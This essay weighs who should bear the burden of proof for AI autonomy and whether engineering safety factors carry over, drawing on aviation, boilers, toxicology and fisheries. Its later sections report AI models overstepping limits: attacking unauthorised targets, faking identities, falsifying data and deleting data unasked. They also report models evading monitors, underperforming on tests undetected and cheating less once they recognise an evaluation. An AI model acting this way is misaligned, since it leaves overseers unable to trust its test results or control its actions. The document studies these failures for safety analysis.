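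Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, even in older industries, although most practitioners believe they do. For AI, the clearest advantage of safety cases is that an outsider can challenge a written argument step by step, which is hard to do with a company's general assurance that it has been careful.

### How Anthropic has applied the burden to itself

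The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in early 2025 allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's danger thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic could not show this for Claude Opus 4 on the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed that threshold, but could not rule it out, so it applied stricter safeguards.

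Here the developer had the burden of proof, and the default was precaution. The rule worked as intended, but it was fairly easy to follow because Anthropic could still release the model with better filters and tighter security. If the default had been to withhold the model, the people judging the evidence would have been under much more pressure.

Anthropic changed the default in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) presents the demanding requirements as recommendations for the whole industry. For instance, a developer "should make a strong argument" that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone, though it has made some commitments that apply when it is confident that competitors are doing the same. The recommended standard of proof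 is still high, but a developer that falls short of it does not automatically have to stop.

In its review of the February risk report, METR judged that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests supported it and nobody had publicly reported such automation since the model's release. If the default had been to wait for an adequate case, the release of a model that was probably safe would have been delayed. Instead, some of the evidence that should have been available before the release came only after it. Relying on evidence from after the release did no harm with Opus 4.6, but it's a poor method for a model that might be dangerous.

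The next dispute was about the speed of AI progress. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research, and one way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to such automation. Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of progress in one. If a normal year multiplied the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81.

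METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, tested whether this was happening. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

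With figures like these, whether Anthropic counts as having met the threshold depends on who has to prove it. Its August risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic would have had to act in the summer if it had needed to rule out a crossing, but could have carried on if somebody had needed to prove one.

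On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its general pace of improvement and its expectations for later models, rather than on what it had seen current models do. The day before, it had published a safety document for its new Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think this model met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

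Accepting a forecast as proof is sensible when the evidence arrives late. Benchmarks reveal an acceleration only after the research that caused it, and Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose that the redactions mattered, which is much better than silence, but readers still have to take the reasoning on trust.

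*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic invited the examination and decided what the public could read of it. A party with the burden of proof in court can also choose its own expert, but the other side can usually see and challenge what the expert relied on.

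Meeting the threshold did not commit Anthropic to stop. It had planned better security, fuller logs of its AI development, more thorough tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports with outside review. On 30 November it went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But a pause on release does not by itself stop a company from training stronger models or using them internally, where AI research happens.

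### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main American proposals, none of which is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the law on medicines, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator were unsure, the developer could not release the model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. If the government could block dangerous models but developers did not need prior approval, the government would in effect have to make the case for stopping a release.

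The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies so that the state could gather its own evidence instead of relying on what developers choose to submit. It would also make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. Liability gives developers a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has proved, but only if the developer and the courts would still exist after the harm, so it is more useful against bounded losses of control than permanent ones. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons would have grown 32-fold by then.

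### Is an impossible burden a ban?

Critics can fairly object that some proposals impose a burden of proof nobody can meet, which amounts to a ban. No developer can collect 30 million years of experience, and Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. A law that demanded a complete safety case for such systems today would stop them. Its supporters should defend it as a ban and specify what evidence would end it.

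The complaint applies equally if regulators bear the burden of proof. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible study could get their top grade for the most dangerous properties of AI. If so, regulators who must have such a study before they can act will never act, and the rule will in practice always permit more autonomy.

Both problems become smaller if the burden of proof grows in stages. A drug company usually tests a medicine on fewer than 100 volunteers, then on several hundred patients, then on thousands, and the evidence from each stage has to justify only the next. Anthropic's policy recommends something similar for sabotage. While the risk is merely plausible, a developer may rely on a simple argument that its models lack the ability. As that argument becomes harder to maintain, the developer has to add access restrictions, monitoring, and evidence that its models aren't inclined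 to deceive.

The 3/*n* rule gives an idea of how quickly permissions could expand. After *n* clean runs, the highest failure rate consistent with the record would produce about 3*m*/*n* failures in the next *m* runs. That number stays at or below one if each stage is at most a third as long as the whole record so far. An agent that started with 1,000 supervised runs would reach three million runs after 28 stages. A company could get through the early stages quickly if they were short, and it could use the agent productively throughout.

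Granting autonomy in stages works for mistakes that people notice and can survive, such as wrong refunds or deleted files. It gives much less protection against a system that behaves well until it has enough access to do serious harm, because its record would be clean at every stage before the last. The record also covers only one model with one set of permissions. When the developer replaces that model with a stronger one a few months later, it has to start a new record unless it can show that the old evidence still applies.

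## How do engineers and regulators set margins in other fields?

For more than a century, engineers have approved bridges, boilers and aircraft without knowing exactly what would break them. Their usual tool is the safety factor, the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load they expect it to bear. If a bridge will carry at most 100 tonnes and engineers design it to hold 200, its safety factor is 2.

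Builders have added spare strength since antiquity, but explicit safety factors are fairly recent. Sven Ove Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) traces the term to an 1858 handbook by W. J. M. Rankine. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for metal under tension. A safety factor is a multiplier, while a safety margin is an added amount, such as the minimum distance kept between aircraft in flight. On a scale that counts doublings, a factor becomes a margin, so a factor of 2 is a margin of one doubling.

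### Where the numbers come from

American airliners have a safety factor of 1.5. Engineers start from the limit load, the greatest load they expect the aircraft to meet in service. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's *Strength and deformation* (2010), the structure must carry that load without harmful permanent bending, and carry 1.5 times as much for at least three seconds without breaking.

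Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, a NASA presentation, recount that American military requirements adopted the 1.5 factor of safety in 1930, at first only for tails, when no one could justify it statistically. The factor was based on the fact that aircraft whose designs implied a factor of about 1.5 were flying safely, rather than on data about accidents or materials.

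Airliners sometimes need the extra strength. In 1979 a Boeing 727 over Michigan rolled into a dive and lost about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds. The crew landed it with substantial damage and nobody died. In 1966 a Boeing 707 over Japan hit a gust considerably beyond its design limit and broke up. Lowering the factor to 1.25 would save about 10 per cent of an aircraft's structural weight, by Modlin and Zipay's figures, but the aircraft would survive fewer gusts and dives.

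The pressure vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has larger factors. *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition of the ASME Boiler* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022) explains the stress limits at ordinary temperatures. The stress in the metal must stay below both its tensile strength (the stress at which it breaks) divided by 3.5 and two-thirds of its yield strength (the stress at which it starts to stretch permanently). For a steel that breaks at 490 megapascals and yields at 260, the first limit is 140 and the second is 173, so the designer has to stay below 140.

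Another division of the code, with more demanding design rules, lets engineers divide by 3 or even 2.4. Dividing by 2.4 would allow 204 megapascals under the first rule, but the yield rule still limits the stress to 173. Cutting the factor by almost a third raises the permitted stress by less than a quarter, because yielding then sets the limit.

The size of a safety factor depends on how much engineers know about a component as well as on how much harm they fear from its failure. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a factor of 3 for nuclear components and 5 for heating boilers, even though failure would be worse in a nuclear component. The ASME code demands extensive quality assurance for nuclear parts and much less for boilers, so a boiler needs more spare metal to make up for having fewer checks.

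### What the factor is supposed to cover

Hansson lists five sources of failure that safety factors are meant to compensate for:

- loads heavier than the designers foresaw
- material weaker than they foresaw
- a faulty theory of how the structure fails
- ways of failing that nobody knows about
- human error, for instance in the design

Engineers can often describe the first two with statistics, by weighing trucks or pulling steel samples apart. The other three are gaps or mistakes in the engineers' understanding, and Hansson doubts that any calculation can correct for the chance that it is wrong.

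Not all practising engineers accept this list. Modlin and Zipay write that the aircraft factor does not cover modelling errors, poor design, variation in materials or manufacturing mistakes. Aircraft builders guard against these in other ways, such as inspections and separate statistical rules for the strength of metals. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* (2021), a conference paper, attributes the great majority of structural failures to human error, and argues that a safety factor cannot, by the nature of such error, cover it.

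The disagreement is partly about intention, because spare strength helps regardless of why it is needed. If a part is designed with a safety factor of 1.5 and the real load is a quarter higher than calculated, the factor is still 1.2 and the part holds. But the part breaks if the designer forgot something that doubles the load, because the factor falls to 0.75. Hansson is right that a safety factor gives some protection against error, but relying on it would be rash because errors have no natural maximum size.

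The same margin also has to cover all five sources at once. Suppose the load is 20 per cent higher than expected, the metal is 10 per cent weaker, and the true stress is 15 per cent higher than a faulty theory predicts. A part with a safety factor of 1.5 could easily survive any one of these errors, but together they reduce the factor to 0.98, and the part fails.

### The same factor with 700 times the risk

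A safety factor does not by itself determine the chance of failure. Suppose a part has an average strength of 150 and carries an average load of 100, which gives a safety factor of 1.5. Strength varies from part to part with a standard deviation of 15, and load varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 20. The part fails when the load exceeds its strength.

If both follow bell curves and vary independently, so does the difference between them. Its average is 50, and its standard deviation is √(15² + 20²), which is 25. The reliability index, written β, is the number of standard deviations between the average difference and failure:

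β = (average strength − average load) / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of strength and load. Here β is 50/25, or 2, and the chance of failure is about 2.3 per cent.

| | Strength | Load | Safety factor | β | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original part | 150 ± 15 | 100 ± 20 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.3% |
| Half the variation | 150 ± 7.5 | 100 ± 10 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.003% |
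| Stronger part | 200 ± 15 | 100 ± 20 | 2 | 4 | 0.003% |

Halving both standard deviations makes failure about 700 times rarer without changing the factor. A manufacturer could get the same safety by making the part a third stronger, as the last row shows. Better control of materials and loads can therefore replace extra steel, which is why a nuclear component can have a smaller factor than a boiler.

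Safety factors from different codes are also hard to compare because they start from different quantities. Each factor in the table is an average divided by an average, whereas aircraft engineers start from the greatest load they expect and boilermakers from the minimum strength of the metal. A factor of 3.5 for pressure vessels and 1.5 for aircraft therefore doesn't mean that pressure vessels are more than twice as safe.

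### Designing to a target probability

Many modern building codes start from the chance of failure. Code writers choose a target for β, then work out which factors would bring typical structures close to it. Designers seldom have to calculate a probability themselves. They apply partial factors, one for each kind of load and material, with larger factors for the things that vary more. In the basic European rules, designers multiply the weight of the building by 1.35 and the weight of people and furniture by 1.5, because the weight of people and furniture is harder to predict.

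This is a clear improvement where there are good data, but the required probabilities are often far smaller than the data can support. Hansson notes that tests of materials often cannot show which of several mathematical curves describes their strength. As with the curves for the danger threshold, the choice matters mainly at the extremes. For the part with an average strength of 150 and a standard deviation of 15, the chance of a strength below 135 is about 16 per cent with either a bell curve or a lognormal curve, which leans slightly to one side. The chance of a strength below 90 is 1 in 32,000 with the bell curve and 1 in 5 million with the lognormal.

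Hansson also imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing design for an unsinkable ship. Sinking is so improbable that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life they could be expected to save, so an economist recommends leaving them off. Hansson thinks a good engineer should refuse, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. This argument doesn't justify every precaution, since any calculation may be wrong. It is persuasive for lifeboats because they are cheap compared with the ship and work whatever causes it to sink.

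Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors* that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. Probabilities are useful for deciding which dangers to tackle first and whether a measure helps, while safety factors deal with dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

### How much risk other industries accept

The online essay *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* collects risk targets from several industries. Its author wants AI developers to be more cautious. The essay gives the figures as logarithms, which the table below converts into ordinary odds.

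| Structure or activity | Event | Highest accepted chance |
|---|---|---|
| American road bridge | Structural failure | 1 in 4,300 over 75 years |
| European house or office | Structural failure | 1.3 in a million per year |
| European concert hall or grandstand | Structural failure | 1 in 10 million per year |
| American nuclear reactor | Damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| American nuclear reactor | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 per year |
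| Airliner | A failure that would normally destroy the aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| American rocket launch | Harm to the most exposed member of the public | 1 in a million per launch |

The airliner's target looks far stricter than the rest in large part because it is stated per hour. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year at a risk of one in a billion per hour has a yearly risk of three in a million, about the same as the bridge's. The aviation target also applies to each kind of failure separately, so the total risk can be higher.

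In 1978, engineers discovered that Citicorp Center, a new skyscraper in New York, might have a 1 in 16 chance of collapsing each year, and they had welders reinforce it.

Reactor cores have been damaged more often than the American target allows. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima badly damaged five cores. That is one damaged core in about 4,000 reactor-years, or two and a half times the target rate. The comparison is a little unfair, because those reactors were old designs and some operated under other countries' rules. But a calculation for a single reactor can easily miss an accident like Fukushima, which flooded three reactors at once.

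Engineering cannot settle what these numbers should be. Özcan found in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk for nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, weighing each technology's benefits against its harm. Companies then have to show that their products are safe enough.

### A hundredth of the harmless dose

Engineers can measure the load at which a beam fails by loading it until it snaps, but toxicologists can't dose people until they are harmed, so they have to estimate the dose at which a food additive starts to harm people.

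In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the FDA, proposed limiting people's daily dose of a substance, per kilogram of body weight, to one hundredth of the highest dose that does no harm to laboratory animals. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram a day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 70 kilograms.

Hansson explains in *Safety Factors* that toxicologists now often treat the safety factor of 100 as 10 × 10. One factor of 10 allows for people being more sensitive than the test animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others. Regulators may divide by 1,000 or even 5,000 if they believe a substance has severe effects on humans.

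The main weakness is that nobody knows how much dividing the dose reduces the risk. Dividing it by 100 divides the risk by 100 if risk is proportional to dose, by 10,000 if risk rises with the square of the dose, and by 10 if risk rises with the square root. Hansson points out that the response at very low doses is always unknown, so the effect of the factor is uncertain.

The starting dose is also less certain than it looks. If none of 50 rats falls ill, the 3/*n* rule from the previous section shows only that the true rate of illness is probably below 6 per cent. If the rate were 6 per cent, people responded exactly as rats do, and risk were proportional to dose, the permitted amount would make 600 people in every million ill. A careless study with few animals is more likely to miss an effect and so support a higher permitted dose, which rewards companies for testing less.

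Even so, the rule is quick and cheap to apply, and regulators can use it without waiting for a full theory of how each substance acts on the body.

### A buffer for miscounted fish

A fish stock can fall so low that it no longer produces enough young to recover. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises European governments on fishing, uses the term B_lim for the total weight of breeding fish below which there is a high risk of reduced reproduction.

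Nobody can count the fish, so scientists estimate the stock from catches and surveys. If managers waited until the estimate fell to B_lim, there would be about an even chance that the real stock was already lower. ICES therefore uses a second, higher level, B_pa:

B_pa = B_lim × exp(1.645σ)

Here σ is the standard error of the estimate on a logarithmic scale, and 5 per cent of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard errors above its mean. Magnusson explains in *Bpa* that the aim is to be at least 95 per cent sure that the stock is above B_lim. When σ is 0.2, the multiplier is exp(0.329), or about 1.4. For one European hake stock, ICES (2025) used a σ of 0.147, which gives a multiplier of 1.27. B_lim for that stock is 61,563 tonnes of female fish, so B_pa is 78,405 tonnes.

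Unlike the hundredfold factor, this buffer is based on a measured error and a stated confidence level, so it can shrink as surveys improve. But like the gap between the town council's trigger and its limit, it allows only for measurement error, not for the possibility that B_lim itself is set at the wrong level.

Albertsen, Bartolino and colleagues (2022), in *Workshop on ICES Reference Points (WKREF1)*, found that this is a serious problem. Across 69 stocks, B_lim ranged from 1.3 to 38 per cent of the size the stock would have if nobody fished it, and in half of the stocks it was below 10 per cent. Biologists have found that some fish start to reproduce less well per head at 15 to 25 per cent of that size, perhaps because they struggle to find mates. One contributor reported that the choice of method affected B_lim more than anything else did.

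Albertsen and colleagues also simulated what would happen if ICES's assumptions about reproduction were wrong. The ICES rule did worse than every general alternative they tried, partly because its limits were low. It produced the smallest long-term catches and the highest risk of the fish stock falling below the limit.

A wider buffer could cover error in B_lim as well as error in counting. If B_lim had a standard error of 0.5, independent of the counting error, the combined σ would be √(0.2² + 0.5²), or 0.54, and the multiplier would rise from 1.4 to 2.4. The 0.5 is invented, and finding a real value is difficult because scientists would have to measure how wrong their own theory might be.

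Albertsen and colleagues instead recommended setting B_lim at 10 to 25 per cent of the unfished stock when the data show no clear danger point. A second workshop raised four main concerns about their proposals, the first of which was about the simpler rules for B_lim (ICES, 2024). Such a percentage is easier to defend in public than a doubtful estimate, but it relies on a generalisation about many stocks rather than evidence about the stock in question.

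### The safe end of the zone

In 2009 the Earth scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed limits, called planetary boundaries, on nine processes such as climate change and species loss. The limits are meant to keep the Earth in the fairly stable state in which civilisation developed. For each process, the researchers looked for something measurable, estimated the range in which a dangerous threshold might lie (the "zone of uncertainty"), and placed the boundary at the safe end of that range.

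A 2015 revision put the zone of uncertainty for carbon dioxide at 350 to 450 parts per million, so the boundary is 350, the bottom of the zone. The town council with the doubtful bridge would apply the same rule by setting its limit at 25 tonnes, the bottom of the surveyor's range of 25 to 60.

The method is attractive because it doesn't need a full probability curve and its margin grows with the uncertainty. But the boundary depends on how wide scientists draw the zone, so two groups with the same beliefs could publish very different boundaries. If the zone covers the middle two-thirds of the possibilities, there is about a 1 in 6 chance that the threshold lies below the boundary. If it covers the middle 95 per cent, that chance falls to 1 in 40.

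Critics' main objection is that many of the nine processes have no known global threshold. The Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental research group, argued in 2012 that this was true of six. For example, fertiliser running into a river can kill the fish there, but no one has identified a worldwide amount of fertiliser that would make rivers everywhere suddenly fail. This kind of damage grows gradually, so setting the boundary means judging how much harm to accept.

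Rockström and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that not every process has a sharp threshold. They argued that gradual damage in one process can still push another past its threshold. For example, clearing forests adds carbon dioxide to the air, which can push the climate past its threshold. That is a good reason to limit gradual damage, but it doesn't show where the limit should be.

Carbon dioxide passed the boundary of 350 parts per million in the late 1980s and is now above 420. Under the method, the world is now in the zone of uncertainty and may or may not have crossed the threshold. Many people will more naturally conclude that scientists set the boundary too low, because humanity crossed it decades ago and has survived.

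### How success wears a margin away

When a safety margin works, nothing fails, so over time the margin can look like waste. *Factors of safety* (2025), an engineer's blog post, describes the two conclusions that people draw from a long run of success. Some see a good reason to keep their current factor, while others decide that past designs were too conservative and that they can reduce it. The post's best-known example of reliance on experience ending badly is the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

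In the nineteenth century, wind wrecked several suspension bridges. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, responded with heavy decks, deep trusses and diagonal stays. He had no theory that could predict how a deck would move in the wind, but he knew that stiff, heavy decks survived.

Later engineers had much better mathematics for how cables and decks share a load. They calculated that a long bridge could carry its traffic and withstand steady wind with far less stiffness than Roebling had used. They built slimmer bridges, which stayed up, and this seemed to confirm that the older ones had been needlessly heavy.

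Washington State's engineers first planned to stiffen the Tacoma Narrows Bridge with trusses 25 feet deep. Leon Moisseiff, a leading expert on the new theory of suspension bridges, proposed a cheaper design with girders only 8 feet deep, on a main span of 2,800 feet. The bridge built to his design opened in July 1940, and its deck rippled in light winds from the start. Engineers tested models in a wind tunnel and were planning changes when, on 7 November, the deck began to twist in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. Each twist changed the airflow in a way that strengthened the next one, and the main span collapsed within hours.

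The bridge could have withstood a much stronger steady wind. Its designers calculated that it had plenty of spare strength. Thicker cables would not have saved it. The trusses on older bridges had also protected them against twisting, which the new equations left out, so engineers who understood the trusses only through those equations saw most of their stiffness as surplus.

The people a margin protects can also use it up. Hansson cites evidence that drivers whose cars have better brakes go faster or brake later, trading some of the extra safety for speed.

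Modlin and Zipay report a common but false belief that early aircraft designers got the safety factor of 1.5 by dividing the breaking strength of aluminium by its yield strength. The ratio for one popular alloy was about 1.5, but the factor was already in use before that alloy arrived. The mistake could be dangerous because the ratio for one steel of the period was only 1.27. An engineer who believed the story might think a steel aircraft needed a factor of only 1.27, and remove strength meant to withstand storms.

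## Do engineering safety factors work for AI autonomy?

A safety factor is easy to apply to AI autonomy by dividing the estimated danger threshold by the factor, but this calculation doesn't show which factor to use. If the best estimate of the threshold is a time horizon of 400 hours, the aircraft engineers' factor of 1.5 puts the limit at 267 hours, and the toxicologists' factor of 100 puts it at 4 hours. Aircraft engineers can justify 1.5 because of what they know about aircraft, and much of that knowledge has no counterpart for AI.

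A safety factor is easiest to defend when five things are true:

- Ratios on the scale mean something, so halving the load has a predictable effect on the danger.
- Engineers can break samples to learn where failure begins.
- Records of past failures show whether the factor is big enough.
- The object behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.
- Failure is gradual, or at least survivable, so people can correct a factor that was too small.

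Other fields use safety factors without meeting all five conditions. Toxicology, for example, doesn't meet the first two, but its hundredfold rule is still useful. AI autonomy is a harder case because it falls short on every condition.

### Half as autonomous, half as dangerous?

Many AI test scores have an arbitrary zero, so doubling a score doesn't mean doubling what it measures. Celsius has the same defect: 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. Time horizon, the length of task a model can do, is better in this respect because a 20-hour task is twice as long as a 10-hour one. But nobody knows how time horizon relates to the danger a model poses.

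Suppose causing a disaster requires a system to complete one long task, and METR's curve gives its chance of success. The table shows what happens when a regulator halves the permitted horizon from 54 hours to 27. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

| Length of the dangerous task | β | Chance of success at 54 hours | Chance of success at 27 hours | Danger falls by a factor of |
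|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1 | 84% | 73% | 1.2 |
| 500 hours | 1 | 9.7% | 5.1% | 1.9 |
| 500 hours | 2 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 4 |

A safety factor of 2 could make a disaster four times less likely or hardly change its probability, and no experiment has shown which row is closest to the truth.

A less capable model may not be safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which agents worked on extremely hard hacking problems. OpenAI had planted an easier target nearby that the agents had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, the older and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4 per cent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A regulator who had set a capability limit between the two models would have permitted Sol and blocked Astra.

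McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), engineers at the University of York, object to rating autonomy on its own. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, they point out that the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home, where it touches frail people, and in a factory, where the people most at risk are maintenance staff. The risk from an autonomous AI system likewise depends on whether it is drawing cats, looking for signs of cancer or attacking computers.

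Car engineers sometimes analyse a part separately from any particular vehicle. McDermid and colleagues report that this was difficult even for an electric motor, because it might drive one wheel or a whole axle and the analysis had to cover every arrangement. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor. Their argument is convincing for most harms, and it suggests setting a safety factor for a system in a particular job. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because an agent that escapes its sandbox has also left the setting its operator analysed.

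Regulators have not agreed on an alternative scale. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it was still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

### Breaking samples and counting failures

Engineers can break a steel bar in a laboratory to learn about the others from the same batch. Evaluators can't responsibly cause a loss of control, so they study smaller failures in simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In some runs it invented false identities and tried to insert harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took malicious actions in two of 500 runs.

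Changing the wording therefore made failure 30 times rarer, whereas the strength of steel doesn't depend on instructions. Results also don't carry over from one model to the next, much as strength tests on one alloy don't apply to another. In a different simulation, by Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, a rate more than 200 times lower.

However, engineers can test safeguards until they fail. OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra deliberately did badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI learned something about the monitors' limits without anyone being hurt. This is a good use of an engineering method, but it measures only how well the monitors work against one model that is following instructions.

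Failure statistics are also scarce. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a personal assessment by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer. According to the assessment, safety engineers usually have years of records and detailed models of cause and effect, while AI companies have benchmarks. A well-run American refinery routinely accepts, at most, about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from any single source of risk. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published even a rough estimate of the risk that remains after all precautions.

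The essay compares a 2023 survey of AI experts, which put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, with a limit set by the physicist Arthur Compton. He had decided to leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was higher than three in a million. The two numbers differ in kind because Compton's colleagues could calculate their answer from known physics, while the survey collected opinions about a whole field over many years. The lack of any such calculation for AI is a stronger criticism of AI companies than the size of the survey's estimate.

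Companies have growing records of minor failures. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra redo the last step of each with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by Astra, compared with 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious misbehaviour meant actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor judged none of either model's cases to be part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/*n* rule, finding none shows only that such cases probably occur in fewer than 1 in 18,000 tasks of this kind. The monitor may also have missed some.

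Companies still describe the risk of the most serious outcomes in words rather than numbers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low rather than very low", and attributed the change to its greater uncertainty after recent incidents. This is an honest description of what Anthropic knows, but a safety factor is a ratio and can't be calculated from a verbal rating.

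### When the sample can recognise the test

Unlike steel bars and laboratory rats, some diesel cars could detect a safety test. Volkswagen programmed them to clean their exhaust properly only during laboratory emissions tests. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, so a safety factor of 2 on the laboratory result would have been almost useless. European regulators now also test cars on real roads.

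AI models have learned to recognise tests without anyone programming them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 transcripts of AI models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The main score is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best.

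These scores measure what a model can recognise when asked, not how often it considers the matter unprompted or whether it then behaves differently. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has verified.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents from six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they are being watched. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, and correct and false descriptions of the purpose changed them in opposite directions.

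An informal experiment on Anthropic's models found the more worrying pattern, in which the newer model reacted much more strongly to being told it was being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, then added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative.

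Even so, these numbers illustrate why a safety factor can't easily cover the problem. An evaluator who had studied Fable 5.1 would have concluded that announcing a test hides a little cheating, and would have multiplied test results by about 1.08 to correct for it. For Fable 5.2, this would have raised the estimate from 7 per cent to 7.5, but the rate without the announcement was 34 per cent. The right factor had risen from 1.08 to nearly 5 in one release, and for the models that Hsu and Arnesen studied, it would have been below 1. The town council could allow for its roadside scale's error because the error was always in the same direction and never more than 15 per cent.

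Evaluators could discard the runs in which a model noticed the test only if its responses showed that it had noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six openly available models and found signals that distinguished tests from ordinary conversation. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses showed no sign that it had noticed, and the internal signals did not reliably predict which responses would. These models were much smaller than the leading ones, which mention tests far more often. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at its second-highest reasoning effort and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Partly for that reason, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

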